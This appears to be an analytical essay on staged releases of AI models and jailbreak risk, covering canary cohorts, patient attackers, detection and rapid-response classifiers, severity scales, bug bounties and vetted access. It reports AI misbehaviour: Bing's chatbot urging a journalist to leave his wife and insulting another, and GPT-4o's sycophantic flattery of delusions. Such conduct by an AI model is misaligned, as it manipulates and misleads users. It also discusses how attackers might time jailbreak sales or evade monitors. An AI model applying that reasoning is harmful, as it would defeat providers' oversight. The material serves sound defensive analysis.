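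Legitimate apps also serve many people through one account. Suppose one account in every thousand belongs to an app with 5,000 users. A cohort of 100,000 accounts would then include about 100 apps and give about 600,000 people access to the new model. The lottery would still reach around 1 percent of everyone, because the apps' users also add to the total number of people, but it would reach many of them in blocks of 5,000. Someone who tried 20 different apps would have an 18 percent chance of finding the new model behind at least one.

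Outsiders can get into a rollout by stealing an access key from a user who was selected for it. In one of the extortion cases in its survey, Anthropic found that criminals had stolen AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from a member of the canary cohort also comes with that member's account history, which may look normal to the provider.

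### Attackers who wait

People who reach a new model early may still delay publishing a jailbreak. On 24 July 2026, about six weeks after his claim about Fable 5, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. He cited responsible disclosure, the custom among security researchers of telling a product's maker about a flaw and allowing time for repairs before publishing it. Nobody else can test a jailbreak that he keeps private, so the announcement doesn't establish that it works. It does show that the same person may publish one discovery within two days and withhold another.

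Pliny publicly said he was keeping a jailbreak secret, but a criminal with the same jailbreak would say nothing. Whether the criminal waits to use it depends on what it is for. Someone who needs a single dangerous answer can get it in the first week and never use the method again, while someone who wants to sell access has good reason to wait until more customers have the model.

Suppose a seller has 5,000 potential customers for a jailbreak, and the company will block it soon after sales begin. At the 1 percent stage, only about 50 of those customers can use it. If the rollout follows Google's rule of thumb and reaches everyone within a few days, a seller who waits four days can sell to all 5,000, unless somebody else finds and publishes the same jailbreak first. Even if there is a 10 percent chance of that each day, there is a 66 percent chance that nobody publishes it during the wait,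 so the seller can expect about 3,300 customers on average. Selling at once would be better only if the chance of nobody publishing it were below 1 percent.

This kind of patience removes much of the advantage of a cohort full of volunteers. In the earlier example, half of the 50 capable people signed up, and a quiet week was strong evidence that the model was safe. If nine in ten of those who succeeded hid their success from the company, the chance of a quiet week with a breakable model would rise from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. A company that initially saw a 50 percent chance that the model was breakable could then lower that estimate only to 38 percent.

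Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores jailbreaks partly on discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the method. On this measure, a public jailbreak gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but the score can rise suddenly if the reporter publishes the method, even though the model hasn't changed. The company also can't score a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and the person who discovered it may be an attacker.

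Patient attackers leave some traces, because they have to try a jailbreak on the new model to know that it works. If the company has a 10 percent chance of detecting each attempt, someone who makes five attempts has a 59 percent chance of escaping notice. If 50 people copied the jailbreak and tried it once each, the chance that all of them escaped notice would be 0.5 percent. Both figures assume that each attempt is equally likely to be detected regardless of whether earlier ones were. This probably overstates the chance of detection, since a monitor that misses a prompt once will probably miss an exact copy of it.

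## Can a small share of users cause a large share of the harm?

For many kinds of misuse, giving a new model to a random 1 percent of a company's users would cause about 1 percent of the harm that a full release would. Suppose 1,000 of the company's ten million users would use the model to write scam emails, and each would cheat people out of $500. A full release would cost the victims $500,000. A random 1 percent cohort would include about ten of the scammers, who would take about $5,000.

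On average, the rule holds even if one person does all the damage. If a single user would steal the whole $500,000, a random cohort has a 1 percent chance of including that user. The average loss is still $5,000, although the actual loss will be either zero or $500,000. The rule fails when many people could each cause the same harm and one of them is enough to cause all of it.

### When one success is enough

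Suppose a jailbroken model can produce instructions for a weapon. Once one user has extracted and posted them, a second user who extracts the same instructions adds little. If a full release would yield 50 such successes on average, a release to a fraction p of users would yield 50p. When the successes are independent, the earlier formula for discoveries applies, and the chance of at least one is about

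1 − e^(−50p).

The chance is 39 percent at 1 percent exposure, 92 percent at 5 percent and 99 percent at 10 percent. The table also gives the chances for less vulnerable models.

| Exposed fraction | Chance of at least one success if a full release would yield 50 on average | If it would yield 5 | If it would yield 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 92% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 99% | 39% | 1% |
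| 100% | Almost 100% | 99% | 9.5% |

If a full release would produce an average of 0.1 successes, the risk is again roughly proportional to exposure. If it would produce an average of 50, far more than the one needed to cause the harm, removing 99 percent of the users still leaves a large risk.

Copying makes this problem smaller for a given number of successes. If the 50 successes came from five discoveries, each used by ten people including its discoverer, the cohort would be safe if it contained none of the five discoverers. The chance of a success at 1 percent exposure would then be about 5 percent instead of 39. The chance of this kind of harm depends on how many people would find a jailbreak independently.

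The same number determines how likely the cohort is to reveal the jailbreak, so a cohort large enough to reveal it will probably also let somebody get the instructions. The company can then prevent an attack only if it notices the failed attempts that came first, or if the user needs time to carry it out.

A small cohort does delay the first success. If a full release would produce the 50 successes at a steady rate over 30 days, the first would come after about 14 hours on average. With a cohort held at 1 percent, it would take 60 days. The delay could be very useful to a company that spends it testing and improving its safeguards, but it would be much less useful on Google's four-day schedule. The chance of a success would be 17 percent by the end of the third day and 84 percent by the end of the fourth, when everyone has the model.

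### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback ends access to the model, but it can't take back answers that users have saved, files that someone has stolen with the model's help, or screenshots that people have shared.

How much a rollback helps depends on whether the attacker still needs the model. Someone who relies on it at every step of a break-in loses it partway through. Withdrawing the model two days into a planned 30-day stage would prevent about 93 percent of a harm that built up steadily, such as email fraud. It would prevent none of the harm from a single answer that a user extracted on the first day, though it would stop other users from extracting other answers.

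People can sometimes limit the harm from a jailbreak by protecting its likely targets. Code that exploits a software flaw stops working on any computer whose owner has fixed the flaw, but there is no similar fix for instructions on making a poison. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the government could help secure likely targets if a jailbreak makes cyberattacks possible for more people.

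A company may also be wrong about who has access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 technology firms and other institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, so that they could defend their software. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly got in the same day. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named its other models, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, which also helped them get in.

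All these accounts rely on Bloomberg. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Still, a live demonstration is fairly strong evidence. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. If that is right, the lack of harm owed more to the group's intentions than to the size of the official list. A group with worse intentions might have used the same route.

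### When the harm is public alarm

A conversation with a chatbot can alarm the public even if it gives nobody a dangerous ability. A company has to consider this separately from misuse, because people who don't have access to a model can still read its output.

For example, Microsoft launched the Twitter bot Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it repeated offensive material that trolls had fed it. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote soon afterwards that a subset of people had carried out a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had overlooked, although it had tested the bot with varied groups of users before launch.

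Tay wasn't a percentage rollout, and the number of attackers is uncertain. But if 500 people had taken part with one account each, a random 1 percent of accounts would have included about five of them. The chance that it included none would have been under 1 percent. Five people might have been too few to influence the bot, but if they had succeeded, everybody on Twitter could have read the results.

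In February 2023, Microsoft was more careful with the chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It admitted people from a waiting list. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) explains that limiting the number of users would let the company find out how people might misuse the chatbot before a wider release. The preview group was small compared with Bing's whole audience, but it included several journalists.

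One of them was Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose account The Irish Times reprinted as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). When he asked the chatbot about its hidden desires during a two-hour conversation, it produced fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation, called itself Sydney, declared its love for him, and urged him to leave his wife. Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot towards its limits, and that it couldn't do any of the things it described. The chatbot also insulted the appearance of Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press and compared him to Hitler, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

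Most testers didn't see this behaviour. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that 71 percent of the ratings for the chatbot's answers were favourable. Microsoft had found that the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, but the company expected most users never to encounter this. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that there had been "literally a handful of examples" in a preview that had grown to as many as a million testers.

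The audience for those examples was much larger. Willison (2023), in *Analytics*, counted 959,000 unique visitors to a blog post in which he had collected some of the strangest conversations. A tweet by Elon Musk linking to the post had 30.4 million views, or about 30 for every tester in Mehdi's figure. (One person can account for several views, so this isn't a count of readers.)

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited every tester in the preview to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, a post from the following week, confirms that a handful of cases in which long sessions had confused the model prompted the limits. Many testers asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 a day.

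Microsoft said it was testing in public to find unusual cases like these, and it found one and changed the product within days, so it is hard to call the preview a failure. However, the preview's small size did little to limit the publicity.

Microsoft had already tried a version of the chatbot quietly in India, and a user there posted a very similar hostile conversation in a public support forum in November 2022. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, suspects that nobody on the relevant teams saw the post because it was so hard to understand. This first small test exposed the same fault but caused no alarm and apparently taught the company nothing. The two tests differed in who received the strange replies and whether anyone at Microsoft read about them, which the fraction of users exposed doesn't measure.

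### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The reaction to Claude Fable 5 was much more severe. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody outside Anthropic could use it because of the bypass that researchers at Amazon had found.

Amazon first told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

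The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down.

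At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

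Anthropic described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

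The administration took the report far more seriously. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) includes an account by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found a jailbreak. According to Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. Another official argued that other companies' models posed less of a threat because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos.

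Some news reports also mentioned a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic. In its later tests, much weaker models wrote the same exploit code, which makes it unlikely that the code showed a dangerous new ability. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that software defenders need to ask. But the officials had to decide within about a day, and a warning from the head of a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic must have seemed hard to dismiss.

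Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government over the next two weeks and trained a new safeguard classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

Blocking 99 percent of attempts can still leave a considerable chance that at least one succeeds. If exactly 1 percent got through and 50 people tried once each, that chance would be 39 percent. But Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, such a success would do little harm.

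### Would a canary have prevented the suspension?

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how much can follow from one team's finding, but not that a canary failed, because Fable 5 was a general release. However, Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

The administration and Anthropic also had a history of distrust. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of those with access to Mythos, and that the National Security Agency had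 been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

If Anthropic had begun with a random 1 percent of accounts, Amazon might still have tested the model. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Claude through its own cloud service, so it would have had a good chance of getting access outside the random selection. Jassy could then have given officials the same warning. They might have reacted more calmly to a model that few people could use, but their order also covered Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners had.

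A canary would have made the suspension much less disruptive. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was suspended. With 1 percent exposure, about 99 percent of those users would still have been on an older model and lost nothing. Bing's new limits likewise affected only the people in the preview. A small rollout may not prevent an overreaction, but it means fewer people are affected.

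### Most jailbreaks unlock little

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can still cause public alarm, but serious misuse is harder to bring about. The earlier calculation assumed that all 50 successes were dangerous, whereas Anthropic argues that the vast majority of jailbreaks won't unlock dangerous behaviour. It says many work only for one narrow kind of request. Others get past a classifier that the company has set to block some harmless requests as a precaution, so the user obtains something that was never dangerous. Anthropic is defending its own product, but the Amazon case fits its argument well.

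Serious jailbreaks can sometimes be found quickly. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. But even a universal jailbreak can release only abilities that the model has. Its user must also want to do harm and have the skill, equipment and time to act on the answers.

These requirements can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a full release leads to 50 successful jailbreaks, one in 50 unlocks something seriously dangerous that people couldn't get elsewhere, and one in ten users is able and willing to exploit it. The average number of serious incidents is then 50 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1. The chance of at least one is 9.5 percent at full release and 0.1 percent at 1 percent exposure. The risk is again almost proportional to exposure, so the small cohort gives nearly all the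 protection engineers would expect.

The fractions in this example are invented, and multiplying them assumes they are unrelated. But somebody clever enough to break a well-defended model is probably better than the average user at exploiting its output. One skilled person can also help many unskilled ones, as Trim did by building a jailbroken Claude into a product. And a more capable model can supply some of the skill its user lacks. If one jailbreak in five unlocked something serious and half the users could exploit it, the average number of incidents would rise from 0.1 to five. A full release would then almost certainly produce at least one, and even a 1 percent cohort would have about a 5 percent chance of doing so.

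## Can detection and patching keep ahead of copying?

Copying makes a jailbreak more dangerous but also easier to catch. Someone who uses a jailbreak once may leave a single odd conversation among millions. If 600 people then paste the same text into the model, the company has 600 more chances to notice it.

The company can also respond without retraining the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals may lag months behind the newest jailbreaks. A separate safeguard classifier is much easier to retrain and replace. Jailbreaks from the early stages of a release can therefore help the company build safeguards for the later ones, which is probably the best argument for gradual release when users copy one another.

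### How much a day's delay costs

To stop a jailbreak, the company has to notice it, confirm that it works and matters, build a fix, and deploy the fix. If 10 people are using a jailbreak and their number doubles every 12 hours, there will be 10 × 2^(t/12) users after t hours, which is 40 after one day and 640 after three. Deploying the fix after one day instead of three would keep the jailbreak from 600 people.

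If the three days consist of 36 hours to notice the jailbreak, 6 to confirm it, 24 to build a fix and 6 to deploy it, saving 12 hours anywhere in this process halves the final number to 320. The jailbreak also gets easier to notice as it spreads. If each user independently has a 5 percent chance of attracting the company's attention, the chance that all of them escape notice is 60 percent for the first 10 users, 13 percent for 40, and well under 1 percent for the 160 users of the second day.

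Releasing the model to a small fraction of users gives the company more time, because copying slows down when few of the people who see a jailbreak can use it. If the number of users copying it doubled every 48 hours, the original 10 would grow to only 28 in three days, compared with 18 hours at the faster rate.

An imperfect fix can stop the spread. If each user brings in two more, blocking slightly more than half of the newcomers reduces the reproduction number to below 1, and the copying eventually dies out.

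The 5 percent chances probably aren't independent, though, since a monitor that misses a jailbreak will tend to miss its copies. The company's chance of noticing therefore depends heavily on how well its detectors catch new jailbreaks.

### Detectors that keep learning

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures how quickly a detector goes out of date. The researchers combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless queries, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

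The researchers then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The current detector sorted each week's prompts into jailbreaks and harmless queries, and they trained the next version on those labels as if all were correct. With false alarms held at 0.1 percent of harmless queries, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Having people label every prompt did no better.

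Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so each detector recognised most of the following week's jailbreaks and could learn from them. It worked much less well when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained only monthly. That detector caught 95.6 percent of jailbreaks at a 0.3 percent false alarm rate, while one they never retrained caught 95.5 percent.

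A detector that doesn't recognise a new kind of jailbreak will label it harmless and learn from that incorrect label. For such cases, the researchers built a second system that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the user's request from the text around it. It then tries that surrounding text with ten other harmful requests and reports a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

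The researchers tested both systems on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in the training data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the second system caught 51 percent of one kind and 79 percent of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10 and 14 percent. On the original data, the second system still missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The researchers suggest using the second system to alert human analysts, and expect it to miss some jailbreaks on first use but to catch any that become popular soon afterwards.

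These results come from fairly easy conditions. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that work for many requests. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. By 2026, the criminal forum users whom Hughes and colleagues followed had moved on to more elaborate methods.

The data are also partly simulated. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers drew ten a day from 76 prompts on one website, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They treated each prompt as first appearing on the day it went viral and ignored its earlier votes, so the data leave out much of the early spread, when a fast response would do the most good.

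### Learning from a single example

The idea of relying on fast adaptation goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which noted that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release. The paper proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole family after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a defence that nobody could break.

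They tested this with six known jailbreak methods and three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked users' prompts. For each method, they took one successful jailbreak, had another AI model write 1,000 variations on it, and retrained the classifier on the results. The success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified attacks, which imitated what people might try after being blocked, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

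When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12 percent. Adding the variations reduced it to about 1.3 percent. This is encouraging, given that users could often defeat the 2023 patch to GPT-3.5 by changing a few words.

A persistent attacker still has a good chance of success after a 15-fold reduction. If a modified jailbreak used to work 60 percent of the time, it would now work 4 percent of the time. Someone who tried 20 modifications would have a 56 percent chance of finding one that worked, if the attempts were independent. They could then share it and start another round of copying, although the company would also have a new example to learn from.

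The experiment shows how well a company can fix a jailbreak once it has found it, but provides little evidence about how long finding one takes. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise harmful answers after the model has given them. They also warn that attackers who understand how the defence adapts may be able to design jailbreaks that evade it.

A July 2026 test suggests that companies can defend a model against techniques already public. The nonprofit FAR.AI collected more than 60 documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI put the cost for the other two models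 at more than $14,200 because its search found none.

All four companies could have read about the same techniques, so the difference probably reflects how much work each had put into its safeguards. But resisting old techniques doesn't make a model safe from new ones. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. And people who can't get a copied jailbreak to work on a well-defended model can try a model with weaker defenses.

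### Deciding what to fix first

A company that receives many reports can't treat them all as emergencies. The draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. It scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
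- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a harmless exercise like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

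The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, later released a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework gives zero to three points for each of four similar measures and adds them up. For example, a jailbreak might get two points each for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, but none for ease of discovery because discovering it takes a great deal of money or special access. Its total would be 6 out of 12. If somebody then posts it where anyone can look it up, it gets three points for ease of discovery and the total rises to 9. If the post includes simple instructions for beginners, the jailbreak might also gain a point for ease of deployment.

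A jailbreak's score and urgency can also fall once the information it unlocks is public, even though publishing the jailbreak itself can make it more urgent. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, finding it would have given attackers a new ability. Today, every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

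CNAS proposes a measure called diffusion, which is how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. At the lowest level, only one expert team can do it. At higher levels, moderately capable groups share methods with one another, then somebody publishes the technique, and finally somebody publishes the prompt itself. Publishing the prompt matters a great deal for copying, because many people who couldn't apply the technique can paste a prompt.

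All three proposals consider how easily people can get a jailbreak now, but not how quickly it is spreading. A jailbreak known to ten people but gaining users every few hours may get a lower score than an old public one that attracts few new users. The company might do better to fix the new one first, and Anthropic's rules would allow this because reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on its framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it yet. The Forum's framework and Anthropic's cover only cyberattacks, so neither would help a company rank a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon.

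Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures should save time in noticing reports and building fixes, but the company still has to confirm that a report is true.

### When users raise the alarm

The company can also learn about problems through the channels where users share jailbreaks. Users can reveal a problem that a small test missed, as they did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, although that problem wasn't a jailbreak. In the small test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

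After the full release, many users complained publicly that the model was excessively flattering and supported even delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Someone in the small test might have thought they deserved the extravagant praise they received, but that would have been harder to believe after seeing strangers receive the same praise for bad ideas. OpenAI says that it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback that weekend, so it isn't clear how much the public posts contributed to its decision to roll back the update.

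OpenAI's response also shows the value of a quick partial fix. It completed the release on Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and finished the full rollback around Tuesday. If a jailbreak had started with 10 users on Friday night and that number had doubled every 12 hours, it would have had 160 users by Sunday night and 2,560 by Tuesday night.

This warning came only after the company had released the update to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since said that it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" stage for people who want to give direct feedback. Before a full release, these volunteers may describe problems that ratings don't capture.

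With a jailbreak, a public warning also recruits copiers, whereas a private report gives the company a head start.

### Paying for private warnings

Companies can encourage private reports with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. When Anthropic began testing payments for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal programme to pay independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers accepted participants up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals dangerous biological information, with Anthropic alone deciding the amount.

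In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading companies with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

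Google has argued that a programme for reporting jailbreaks isn't the right solution, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support this, at least for known kinds of attack. Even if a lasting solution takes years, a company can still use a report to block the jailbreak it describes.

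OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing bounties require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which may prevent them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

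People who discover a jailbreak can also sell it instead of reporting it for a bounty. If all 5,000 potential customers in the earlier example bought it, any price above $7 would earn the seller more than Anthropic's maximum payment. Some discoverers would still report it because selling is risky or because they don't want to help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also worry that researchers who try to report a jailbreak but get no useful response might publish it to force a fix.

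They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, warn every affected company and allow publication after a limited time. Gleave has a professional interest in the subject because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, but a single report to all the companies would save time when a jailbreak works on several models. The leading developers already share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms, and SpaceXAI isn't among them. Membership isn't enough, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's model even though Google is a member.

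### False alarms

A fast patch can block honest users. Suppose people send ten million messages in a day, and 640 of them contain a new jailbreak. A detector that missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks and blocked 0.1 percent of harmless messages would block 638 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless messages. Only about 6 percent of the messages it blocked would be jailbreaks.

This problem is easy to overlook in *JailbreaksOverTime*, where about one prompt in six was a jailbreak. The researchers found only 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3 percent, in the sample of ordinary conversations they used for harmless queries. Repetition can help analysts sort the alarms, because many of the 638 jailbreaks will have nearly the same wording. But honest people also copy popular prompts, so repeated text isn't enough to identify a jailbreak.

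A company can block broadly at first and become more selective later. With its new classifier for Fable 5, for example, Anthropic blocked more harmless programming requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a separate change, in which Anthropic adjusted its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. Until a company makes such a correction, honest users bear much of the burden of a quick response.

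### Private sharing and first use

Jailbreaks that people share privately are harder for the company to detect. It can still see the prompts on its own servers, but its analysts have no public post to learn from. A seller like Trim could make detection even harder by rewording the jailbreak for each customer and sending all the requests through one account. However, keeping a jailbreak within a small group also limits how many people can copy it.

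Like a rollback, even a fast response can't undo what the first users have already done. In the doubling example, any of the first 10 users may have obtained instructions for a weapon before the company blocks the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues also caution that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm.

Detection and patching work better when people try a new jailbreak on something mild first, such as getting the model to swear. Hobbyists who share a jailbreak will probably give the company many of these early warnings before anyone uses it for something dangerous. But someone who develops a jailbreak privately to get one dangerous answer may ask for that answer first.

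## Does choosing who gets access work better than choosing at random?

A company worried about a patient attacker can try to keep that person out altogether by vetting its first users instead of choosing them at random. It checks who people are and what they want the model for, and admits only those it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did this with models whose hacking abilities worried them or the US government.

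### Three releases by invitation

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the partners would use the model to find and fix flaws, and that the company didn't plan to release it generally, a decision it made itself. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

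A week later the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and from then on the government also helped decide who got access. Its export control order forced both models offline. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls. On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for.

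OpenAI had less choice about GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. The government had approved each of the 20 or so partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected such tight limits. After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

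The two sides describe the end of the preview differently. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to end it. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official replies that no such permission is "required or granted", and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official may be formally right, since an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. But the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before the preview began, so its request to OpenAI must have been hard to refuse.

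Google made its own decision about access to Gemini 4 Argon, while taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that on 30 September Google gave Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts in its Fairwind Program and said their feedback would help strengthen the safeguards. On 13 October it opened the model to developers and paying subscribers. OpenAI's preview and Google's each lasted 13 days, so vetting only briefly delayed wider access to those two models, whereas Anthropic has kept the Mythos models limited to vetted users.

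### What a quiet preview shows

Vetting can limit harm more than a lottery of the same size. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a company's ten million users want to break its model. A random draw of 10,000 users would include one of these attackers on average, with a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Suppose the company instead admits 10,000 people by approving 50 staff at each of 200 organisations. If the checks keep out nine in ten attackers, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one falls below 10 percent. This difference matters most when one success is enough to cause the harm.

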